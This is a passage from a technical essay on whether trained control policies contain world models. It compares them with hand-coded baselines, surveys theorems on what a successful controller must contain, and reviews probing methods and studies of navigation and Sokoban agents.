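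Small tests can also make a baseline controller look better than it is. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller had looked good enough on the five starting conditions that the agent could see. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%, whereas forty out of forty lower that limit to about 7%. The study's own samples are also small, with about three sessions per model on each task, models from a single company, and one training run for each trained policy.

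### Rules for controlling fluids

Coding agents have done at least as well in fluid dynamics, where a controller might blow jets of air around a cylinder to reduce its drag. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compared the agents' best programs with the best reinforcement-learning policy on 13 benchmarks, allowing both the same number of simulation steps. The programs scored higher on eight benchmarks, the same on two and lower on three. The step count doesn't include the information about fluid control already in the agents' language models. That would matter if the comparison were about learning efficiency, but a performance floor can be built using any prior knowledge.

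In a turbulent channel, one untrained program reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best trained policy. At each point on the walls, the program rescales two current velocity measurements, computes their weighted sum, and averages the result with those at neighbouring points. It uses no past measurements, so a trained policy's success in this channel is no reason to think that the policy remembers past flow.

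The other program controls a thin film of liquid running down a surface. Waves in the film take time to travel from the sensors to the place where their height matters, so the program measures the shape of each wave, waits eleven time steps and then acts. It also blends each action with the previous one. Because this rule uses memory, its score isn't evidence against memory in a trained network. At most, the score shows that a short delay line is enough, so a network's success at the task isn't evidence that it keeps a longer record or has learned to simulate the film.

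### The Bug rule and the blind navigator

These studies compare performance and mostly do not examine the inside of the trained network. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* is the clearest case of a study of how a trained network works that also uses a hand-coded controller as a lower bound on performance. The researchers trained a recurrent network to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agent had no camera or touch sensor and received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. It was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. After about two billion training steps, the researchers tested it in 18 houses it had never been in.

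The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of runs. Its path efficiency, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failed runs counted as zero, was 62.9%. These scores might suggest that the agent builds a map as it goes. To test how well a robot could do without a map, the researchers programmed the wall-following Bug rule and told it the better way around each obstacle, which the trained agent had to work out for itself. The Bug always reached the goal, but its path efficiency was 46%.

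A separate decoding network then used the agent's final hidden state to draw the free floor space near the agent's route. The overlap between the drawn and true floor space, divided by the total area that either covers, averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network of the same architecture. The decoder could often place a wall that the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. Part of this skill must have come from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like, but the 20-point difference between the two networks came from what their hidden states contained.

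An agent may not use the map that a decoder can extract from its memory to navigate. The researchers therefore let the first agent walk from a start S to a target T, then transplanted its final hidden state into a second agent at S and sent that agent to T. The second agent had the same architecture and reward but was trained separately, starting with such transplanted memories. Its path efficiency was 85.0%. The same memory helped equally on the way back from T to S.

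The difference between 85.0% and the first agent's 62.9% overstates the effect. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored roughly 72%, partly because the test leaves out runs in which the first agent never arrived. Memory from an untrained network that was led along the same route helped no more than an empty one. About 13 of the 22 points are therefore due to what the trained agent had stored.

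The second agent skipped many of the loops and dead ends that the first agent had walked into, and it cut across floor that the first had never crossed. In runs where the first agent had done worse than average, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first one's path, and 0.55 metres on the way back. A stored list of moves would not produce such shortcuts. The memory was also selective, since the agent's past positions were harder to decode if they lay on a detour.

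This is good evidence that the hidden state contains spatial information that a network can use to navigate. It is less direct evidence about the first agent, because the second agent learned to use the transplanted state during its own training.

### What beating the floor shows

The blind agent beat the Bug by 17 points, so it was not simply following that rule, even with perfect choices of left and right. The agent could still have lacked a map, because a better mapless rule might leave the wall sooner, or exploit the fact that rooms tend to be rectangular and doors tend to be in certain places. A network could store such regularities in its weights during training and apply them in any house without recording anything about that house. Ruling out every mapless rule would take a theorem about what success requires, not a comparison with one rule, but a coding agent could at least try to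 write a stronger mapless rule.

The untrained baseline reached the goal 100% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the trained agent. Reaching the goal is therefore no evidence that the agent has a map. If the study had reported only success rates, there would have been no advantage from training to explain.

The agent uses memory over long distances, but this doesn't show that it has a map either, because the Bug also needs memory and has no map. When the researchers limited the agent's memory to the current observation, success fell to almost zero, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel. A shortened memory puts the network in conditions it never trained for, so they also trained new networks with fixed memory lengths. These did better, but even the network with 256 steps of memory, the longest that was practical to train, performed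 worse than the full agent.

A linear probe on the hidden state could also predict, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent's last move had hit something. The Bug would presumably pass the same test, since it can't do its job without registering collisions. We would expect almost any competent navigator without sight to detect collisions, whether or not it has a map.

Results from sighted agents are a further reason not to infer from a high score that an agent has a map. A trained agent with a depth camera takes much shorter routes than a blind one, and one from an earlier study reached a path efficiency of 83%. But when the researchers tried to decode floor plans from a sighted agent's memory, the results were mixed. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), while the trained one scored higher on a measure of accuracy that weights free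 and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Sighted agents thus beat the untrained rules by a wider margin than blind agents did but gave weaker evidence of a map, perhaps because an agent that can see the room has less need to remember it.

The evidence that the blind agent has a map therefore comes from the decoding and the transplant. The Bug comparison came first and made one simple explanation of the agent's performance less likely. *Emergence of Maps* uses the Bug only for that comparison. Training the same decoder on the few values that a Bug rule stores would have provided a second baseline, showing how much of a house's layout the decoder can guess from a memory that holds almost none of it.

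### Equal scores and different responses to change

In one variant, the researchers trained the blind agent's architecture in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from run to run. It learned nearly perfect routes, with a path efficiency of 99%, and stopped following walls, but it never reached the goal in any other house. An agent with a general method of navigation and a good map of the training house could have earned the same score there, so only testing in a different house would have distinguished the two.

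Even comparing individual actions can miss such a difference. On the cylinder benchmark, Garnier and colleagues computed the actions that PPO, SAC and the coding agent's program would take in each of 400 recorded flow states. PPO's action was within 0.05 of the program's in 21.75% of the states, and SAC's in 14.5%. PPO was also closer to the program on average. But when the researchers extended the run from 80 steps to 400, PPO became unstable soon after the point where its training runs had ended, while SAC and the program kept the flow under control.

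Two controllers that respond differently to a change must be different functions of their observations, but they may still work on the same principle. Three of the hopper controllers in *ControlHarbor*, all linear laws that Claude Opus 5.5 had tuned by search, had returns of 3,515, 3,328 and 3,277. With gravity 10% stronger, they succeeded in 6%, 100% and 94% of runs. They have the same form but different gains. If one of them had been a neural network, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap in success rates for evidence of a richer mechanism.

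A perturbation test is most informative when the competing explanations predict different results. Moving the goal by a metre would distinguish memorised routes from general navigation, and a push of varying size would distinguish an integrator from a memoryless rule. The test should also use changes that the controller could not have been designed or trained to handle. The coding agents in *ControlHarbor* could read the list of perturbations in their instructions, so their controllers may be robust only to those perturbations. Two controllers may also store different things yet respond alike to every change, as the two versions of the integral controller do until the motor reaches its limit.

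## Theorems about what any successful controller must contain

According to several theorems, any controller that succeeds at a certain kind of task must contain a model of its surroundings. A result of roughly this form is needed to show that no navigator can succeed without a map. The theorems differ considerably in what they count as a model, and none assumes that the controller was trained.

### The good regulator theorem

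In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that regulates a system well has to model it. They hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates an organism's chances of survival.

In their set-up, a system produces an event s, such as a change in the weather, and a regulator responds with an action r, which may be chosen at random. Together, s and r determine an outcome z, such as the temperature of a room. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as any regulator could, in the sense of minimizing their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

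An optimal regulator's responses to any one event s must all lead to the same outcome. If two of them, r₁ and r₂, led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes. The regulator could therefore use just one response for each event without doing any worse. This simplified regulator is a function, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call it a model because its actions are the system's events mapped through h.

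Conant and Ashby prove less than they state in their title. For example, a regulator for a heater with two identical switches could toss a coin on cold days to decide which one to press. The room would be just as warm as without the coin, but the regulator's actions would no longer be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but say that all such regulators are unnecessarily complex.

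The mapping h can also be constant. In a room so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that the regulator is deterministic, and that this is not meaningful evidence of a model. The blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

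*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) reaches a stronger conclusion by making a stronger assumption, an information bottleneck that limits how much information the regulator can carry forward. Under a fairly general condition of this kind, any regulator that is both optimal and minimal must build an internal model of the system.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more rigorous result. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises its classical form for linear systems. A controller that cancels every disturbance of a certain class, even when the system's parameters change slightly, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances.

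In the example controller, a constant push follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t). At rest, the integrator follows the same rule, z(t+1) = z(t), with z = 10d, so the integrator is a scaled copy of whatever generates the push.

The memoryless rule u = −0.5x − 0.3 doesn't contradict the principle, because the rule cancels only one push and the principle concerns a whole class of disturbances. The copy a controller needs depends on the class. For example, if a push of 0.3 reverses direction at every step, the integral controller leaves the object swinging by about 0.19 on either side of zero. The controller would need a second variable that changes sign at every step to cancel that push as well.

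*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states the assumptions of a version of the principle that doesn't require linearity. It assumes that the environment generates the disturbances and is unaffected by the controller or the plant, and that the controller observes the plant's full state. It also assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there. After that, the controller's internal state must change independently of its observations, and each state of the environment must occur with exactly one state of the whole system.

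Under these assumptions there is a map μ from the environment's states onto the controller's states that satisfies

μ(next state of e) = next state of μ(e),

where e is any environment state that can still occur. In other words, the controller behaves like a simplified copy of the environment. For the constant push, the map is μ(d) = 10d.

Baltieri and colleagues consider two of the assumptions strong. One is that the controller stops depending on its observations, which is false of a controller that has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin. The other is that each environment state is paired with a single state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify. Without that pairing, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself, but not that it models the environment alone. The example controller doesn't quite qualify, because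 it approaches zero without ever reaching it, but the linear version covers it because that version requires only convergence.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby's theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, resolve the conflict by changing what "model" means. Their theorem covers every agent that regulates successfully in a deterministic, discrete-time setting.

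They describe the agent and the environment as two machines. The agent has a set X of internal states, a function r that gives its action in state x, and a function u that gives its next state from its current state and a sensor reading s. The environment has a set Y of states and a function e that turns its current state and the agent's action into a new state y′ and a reading s:

(y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

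At each step, the pair (x, y) therefore becomes the pair (u(x, s), y′).

An observer then chooses a good set G, the pairs that count as success. For a thermostat, G might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set R, a non-empty set of pairs that is forward-closed, meaning that a pair in R always moves to a pair in R. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves G.

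The beliefs come from reading R one agent state at a time:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

This is the set of environment states that can accompany x within R. The observer interprets this set as what the agent believes about the environment when the agent is in state x.

An arbitrary assignment of beliefs would mean nothing, so Virgo and colleagues require the beliefs to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and receives the reading s can narrow down the new state to

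update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}.

The person may forget some of this information, so the new belief can be a larger set, but it must include every state that is still possible. The map ψ is consistent if update(ψ(x), r(x), s) lies inside ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s.

This condition is equivalent to forward-closure. For any y in ψ(x), the pair (x, y) is in R, and one step later it becomes (u(x, s), y′). If R is forward-closed, this new pair is also in R, so y′ belongs to ψ(u(x, s)). The updated set consists of exactly these states y′, so the beliefs are consistent. Conversely, if the beliefs are consistent, every pair in R moves to another pair in R. Because R lies inside G, the agent also always believes that it is succeeding.

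The beliefs attributed to the example controller depend heavily on the choice of R. Its internal state consists of the latest position reading and z, and the environment's state consists of the true position and the push. Suppose the reading is 0 and z is 3. If the observer takes R to be the set of resting points, the controller believes that the push is exactly 0.3. Suppose instead that the good set contains all the states in which the reading is correct and the object is within 0.5 of zero, and the observer takes R to be the largest regulating set inside it. In the same internal state, the controller then believes only that the push is between about 0 and 0.6. Both sets of beliefs update consistently, and nothing in the controller gives a reason to choose one over the other.

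Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. The doorstop has only one state, *, so the belief attributed to it, ψ(*), is always the whole of R, the set of world states in which the door stays open. This belief is consistent, and R may be very complicated, but nothing that happens to the doorstop changes the belief. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. The beliefs attributed to the detective would track real knowledge of the case. Many agents fall between these extremes.

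Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set R explains its success. These choices are constrained because R must be forward-closed under the real dynamics. But every controller that keeps its system in a good set has a model in this sense, including a PID loop and a Bug rule that reaches its goal and stops, so showing that a trained policy has one shows only that the policy works.

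### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the agent always sees the current state, and that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, with every state reachable from every other.

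The agent must also take goals as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Here δ bounds the agent's regret, the fraction of the best possible success probability that it misses.

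To extract the model, a researcher gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, but the researcher doesn't know this figure. The robot must commit to one of two buttons, then push the door ten times. If it pressed the left button, it meets the goal if the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed the right button, it meets the goal if the door opens more than r times.

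The researcher repeats this for every r from 0 to 10. An optimal robot presses the right button up to r = 6 and the left button from r = 7, because 7 is the median number of openings. The researcher can infer from the switch at 7 that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow this range, and the switching point is less precise if the robot is not quite optimal.

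Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, since each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the button press as one. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15. For a thousand attempts, the bound falls to 0.015. An agent that handles long sequences of sub-goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if it often fails.

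The proof requires goals that take more than one step. An agent that only has to achieve the best immediate result needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues show that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about how large the probabilities are.

The method was also tested on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee the accuracy of the extracted model. The model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

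*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state. The regret δ must now be below one half, because an agent that presses either button with equal probability gets at least half of the best possible score, yet its choices reveal nothing. The new bound is slightly looser, at 0.020 instead of 0.015 for the door with a thousand attempts and δ = 0.1. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals that offer a choice between just two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

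Cifuentes points out that the extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It covers even an agent that receives the same observation in every state. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out. After the first choice, moving at random is optimal, since nothing penalises delay. If the goals referred only to observations, such an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

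### A hand-written agent that meets the conditions

Richens and colleagues assume nothing about learning in their proof, although they write that a general agent "must have learned" a model. They state that the proof holds for any agent that meets the regret bound, regardless of its training or architecture.

A short program could meet the bound on the goals that the extraction uses. Suppose an engineer measures the transition probabilities and puts them in a table. For each bet, the program looks up the relevant probability, calculates the median number of successes, and presses the corresponding button. It then moves at random. Cifuentes's proof shows that this behaviour is optimal for these goals. The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, but the extraction uses only bets like these. Running it on this program would recover the engineer's table to within the error bound, even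 though the program never plans a route and can do almost nothing except answer these bets.

The theorem does not cover most hand-coded controllers, because they don't accept goals of this kind. An integral controller only holds one variable at a set value, and a gait generator only walks. The theorem also leaves out many learned policies. The blind navigator takes the coordinates of its goal as an input, but its only task is to reach a single place, so the theorem does not guarantee that it has a world model. Evidence that such policies have one has to come from experiments.

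The extraction also depends only on the agent's choices. If a hand-written program and a trained network make the same choice for every goal, the researcher will extract the same model from both, with the same error. Showing that a trained network contains a world model, in the sense of any of these theorems, therefore doesn't by itself show what learning added. Researchers comparing the network with a hand-coded controller have to examine how rich each system's model is and how each system stores it.

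### What the theorems still say about trained agents

The best defence of the theorems is that nobody knows in advance what a trained network contains, whereas the engineer already knows what is in the table. The network's weights began as random numbers, and before training it would have failed the bets. If it now meets the regret bound, it must encode the transition probabilities, and it can only have got them through training. A researcher can establish this without access to the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general agent without also producing a world model, and that an agent can't be general in a world too unpredictable to model.

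Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, strengthens this reply. His theorems assume only low average regret over a set of tests, allow random choices, and use tests that refer to future observations instead of hidden states. This avoids the oddity Cifuentes noticed and leads to a result about memory.

Suppose a drone is hovering level and still. In one case the wind has been blowing from the left, in the other from the right, and the drone's current observation is the same in both. The test is a bet on whether the drone would drift to the right if it stopped correcting. If its memory is the same in both cases, it makes the same bet in both, and in one of them this is the wrong bet. Nayebi proves that its average regret is then at least

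q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ),

where q is how often the tests involve such a clash, and γ is how far the true probabilities are from one half. If the right answer is 90% certain (γ = 0.4) and half of the tests involve a clash, the regret is at least 0.22. A policy that does better than this must remember something that distinguishes the two winds.

Nayebi states that this necessity is relative to the tests, since no theorem can show that an agent must keep distinctions that nobody tests. He also has to exclude sets of tests on which one constant answer nearly always wins, because a policy with no model would pass them, much as the regulator in the insulated room succeeds without one.

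This defence works for agents that pass a broad set of tests. It can turn measured competence into a guarantee about what the agent encodes, which a probe alone can't do. But it compares the trained agent with an untrained one. The integral controller also stores which way the wind has been blowing in the sign of z, so the memory result doesn't distinguish it from a trained network either.

### Comparing how rich the models are and how they are stored

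Richness can be compared one transition at a time. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is memoryless, deterministic and not fully optimal, no regret bound below 1 holds for it at every goal depth. They therefore certify single transitions. For each one, they use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and they bound the error of the extracted estimate by

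1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

Their check needs the true probability as an input, which researchers can usually obtain in a simulator. Running the check on a trained agent and on a hand-written one that accepts the same goals would give two lists of certified transitions. The trained agent's list might include transitions that the engineer never thought to model, or leave out ones that rarely affect success.

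Ruffini proposes a single number for the whole controller, which is how much shorter the shortest possible description of the world becomes once the controller's program is available. For an integrator the reduction would presumably be small, because its program contains little information about the world beyond the fact that disturbances tend to persist. No algorithm can compute this number exactly, and estimating it for a large network would be difficult, but it makes "contains a model" a matter of degree.

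The internal model principle suggests testing single-task controllers by widening the class of disturbances until the hand-coded baseline fails. If a trained policy cancels both the constant push and the reversing one, it does something the integral controller can't. An engineer could then add the missing variable to the baseline and try an even wider class. The guarantee behind this test is weaker for neural networks than for linear controllers because, as Ruffini notes, no equally complete version of the principle exists for nonlinear systems in general.

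The theorems place less constraint on how a controller stores what it must contain. The rewritten version of the example controller, which remembers its last action instead of z, also contains a copy of the constant push, because its stored action settles at −d. Both versions satisfy the internal model principle, although they respond differently to ablation. Similarly, the betting program stores the door's probability as a single table entry, while a network might spread it over thousands of weights, but the extraction would return the same number for both.

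One of Nayebi's results limits how much the memories of two agents can differ. If both agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither keeps any distinction the tests don't require, their memories match up to a relabelling, whether or not the agents were trained. A minimal hand-written controller that passes the tests therefore shows which distinctions any successful network has to preserve. If the network's memory also separates histories that the controller merges, the tests don't require that separation. However, the relabelling can be any invertible function, so a linear probe may read a quantity easily from one memory and fail on the other, even when both contain the same information.

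## What probes read from controllers, untrained networks and raw inputs

A high probe score can have a mundane explanation. The probe may be flexible, the observations may be informative, or the policy may visit only states in which the answer is easy to guess. Language model researchers were the first to work on the problem of flexible probes, and studies of learned policies have since adopted their remedy.

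### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, an older language model, produces for each word in a sentence. A probe could score high because the vectors encode parts of speech, but a flexible probe can score just as high if the vectors only identify the words, by memorising each word's part of speech.

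To measure how much a probe can memorise, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They call this a control task, where "control" means an experimental comparison and has nothing to do with steering a machine. A word keeps its random label in every sentence, so a probe can do well on any word it met in training, but only by memorising. The measure is

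selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence of a word would be a different test, because no rule would then connect words to labels. Even a probe that could memorise a great deal would do no better than chance on new sentences.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
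| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may have come from memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

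Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly. A control task for a policy needs something that recurs, as words do. In a grid world, a researcher could give each square a random label. A drone hardly ever makes exactly the same observation twice, so the researcher would first have to divide its positions and speeds into cells.

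Belinkov also describes a baseline that transfers more easily. It is a second network trained on data in which the probed property never varies, so encoding the property does not help with its task. In language experiments, probes could often predict the property from such networks anyway. For the drone, the researchers would train the second network in constant wind, then probe both networks in changing wind. If the scores were equal, training to cope with changing wind could not explain the first network's score.

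### When a world model counts as learned

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn concerns of this kind into a definition. Let o be a network's input, h(o) its internal activity, and m a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, gives g(h(o)) = m. This is an ordinary probe, and the condition is easy to meet, so Li and colleagues add three more:

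- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives m. If a linear probe can find the robot's position in the camera image, finding it in the hidden layer says nothing about what the network computed.
- The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output gives m. A network that has to report the robot's position will contain it.
- The model is *causal* if m determines at least some varying aspect of the output. Researchers usually test this by changing the activity and observing what the network does.

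Task accuracy is deliberately missing from the list. Li and colleagues remark that it is easy to write a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table, and that calling this a model of the game seems unhelpful. The theorem of Richens and colleagues takes the opposite approach by extracting a model from an agent's choices, regardless of how the agent makes them.

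For a policy with memory, whether a variable counts as learned depends on how much of the past counts as input. The integrator z from the earlier example isn't a linear function of the current position, so by that standard it counts as learned, even though nobody trained the controller. If the input is the whole history of positions, z is their sum and doesn't count as learned. Li and colleagues give a more general warning, based on a theorem by Floris Takens. If a system has n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of one of them are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state. A network that seems to have learned hidden variables may therefore have received them in its input.

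The same objection applies to the drone policy, because two observations and one action are enough to compute the push. An input baseline given only the current observation would not show this, and would make the network look more impressive than it is.

### A controller that stores nothing

Feedback can produce a high probe score even if the probe is as simple as possible and the controller has no memory. As an invented illustration, take an object of unit mass that slides along a line without friction, with position x and velocity v. The controller pushes it towards zero with the force

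u = −(10x + 11v).

The motion is the sum of two decaying parts, one proportional to e^(−t) and the other to e^(−10t). The fast part soon becomes negligible. In the slow part v = −x, so the formula gives u = −(10x − 11x) = x. The table shows the object's motion from rest at x = 1.

| Time (s) | x | v | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | −10.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | −0.597 | −3.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.673 | −0.666 | 0.599 |
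| 1 | 0.409 | −0.409 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.150 | −0.150 | 0.150 |

After one second, the force and the position differ by about 0.1%. A linear probe on the single number u, trained on data from that point onwards, would recover the position almost perfectly, and someone who didn't know the formula might conclude that the controller keeps track of where the object is. A control task would not reveal the mistake, because a probe with one slope and one offset can memorise almost nothing. The mistake can be identified using the criteria of Li and colleagues. The representation is not learned, because the position is part of the observation, and it is not emergent, because u is the output.

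The probe works because feedback makes the velocity depend on the position. If we break that dependence and train a new linear probe on u each time, the score falls.

| Data | Variance in x that a new probe on u explains | Slope of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed runs, after the first second | almost 100% | 1 |
| Runs with continual random jolts | 100/1,310, or 7.6% | −0.008 |
| Independent x and v of equal variance | 100/221, or 45% | −0.045 |

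The last row follows from the formula. If x and v each have variance 1, then u has variance 10² + 11² = 221, and x accounts for 100 of it. The slope has changed sign because u no longer equals x but falls as x rises, as expected of a force that pushes the object back. The original probe, which takes u as the position, would be useless on these data, with a squared error 242 times the variance of x.

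Probe results can differ even when all the data come from the controller's own runs, as the first two rows show. When the jolts are independent from moment to moment, x and v are uncorrelated and v has ten times the variance of x, so u mostly reflects velocity. A trained network that had learned the same law would also have to compute u, so a probe on its last layer would give the same range of answers.

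### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined an input baseline with a causal test. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent is a recurrent network whose three layers run three times before each move. It trained on 250 million moves without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

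Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Linear probes used these numbers to predict two things about the square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the raw observation of the square.

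"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore report an F1 score averaged over the five possible answers. For each answer, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The table compares probes on the observation with probes on the network's final layer.

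| What the probe reads | Steps: observation | Steps: network | Pushes: observation | Pushes: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| A 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The one-square comparison favors the network, because its 32 numbers for a square already include information from the surrounding squares, while the baseline uses only the square itself. Giving the baseline a 3×3 patch roughly doubles its score but leaves a gap of more than 0.4. A sufficiently powerful probe on the whole board could presumably close the gap. Sokoban is deterministic and fully visible, so a program that simulated the agent could work out its future moves from the board. The agent makes those moves readable by a linear function, which is all that the "learned" criterion requires.

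The probe on u exploited the link between position and velocity, and these probes could similarly be exploiting the agent's habits instead of reading a plan. One experiment makes this less likely. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for its first five moves, the predictions they decoded from its memory became more accurate from one round of computation to the next. The board did not change during these moves, so a probe on the observation could not have improved.

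For the causal test, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity of the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. At the final layer, this made the agent solve 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels by the long route. Random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. Across the five sets of random directions they tried, the walking figure had a standard deviation of 38 points, so the pushing levels are the more convincing comparison.

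A hand-coded player could be a useful addition to these tables, depending on which kind is chosen. A search program that writes its route into a list would score close to 1 because the list already contains its future moves. A reactive rule with no plan would be more informative, because probing its variables would show how well a player's future moves can be predicted without planning. However, such a rule would probably get stuck in most levels, and the future moves of a player that gets stuck early may be much easier to predict.

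### Goals that the observation already contains

A preliminary experiment used another game, Craftax, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on it for a billion steps, then used linear probes on its activations to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. These probes were highly accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, since what the agent sees and carries usually makes it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

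Compared with the input baseline, the probes offer no evidence that the agent represents goals beyond what it sees, at least in a linear form. Without that baseline, the first result would have looked like the discovery of goals inside the network. However, the researchers also retrained copies of the agent on single goals, such as hunting cows. Transplanting a small share of the changed weights, between 500 and 50,000, into the original agent was enough to make it do as well on the new goal as the retrained copy. Some of what distinguishes one goal from another may therefore lie in the weights, which probes on the network's activity don't measure.

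### Hidden states with a known answer

In Sokoban and Craftax, researchers had to guess what the agent might represent. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, removed the need to guess by training agents to steer automata with a few states and fixed rules. At each step, a symbol drives the automaton. The agent chooses this symbol with probability c, usually one half, and otherwise it is random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and earns a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns the reward if the final number is even.

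Because the rules are known, the best possible policy follows from working backwards. If V(q, r) is the chance of winning from state q with r steps left, then

V(q, r) = c · (largest V(q′, r−1) over the symbols) + (1 − c) · (average V(q′, r−1) over the symbols),

where q′ is the state that each symbol leads to. This is an analytic controller that tracks the state exactly, and Allchin uses its success rate as the ceiling for reward. The probe has its own scale:

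recovery = (accuracy − accuracy of always naming the commonest state) / (1 − accuracy of always naming the commonest state).

As a further baseline, the same kind of recurrent network was trained directly to name the state, and it was right essentially every time. A reward-trained network with low recovery therefore had the capacity to track the state but did not learn to do so in a linearly readable form.

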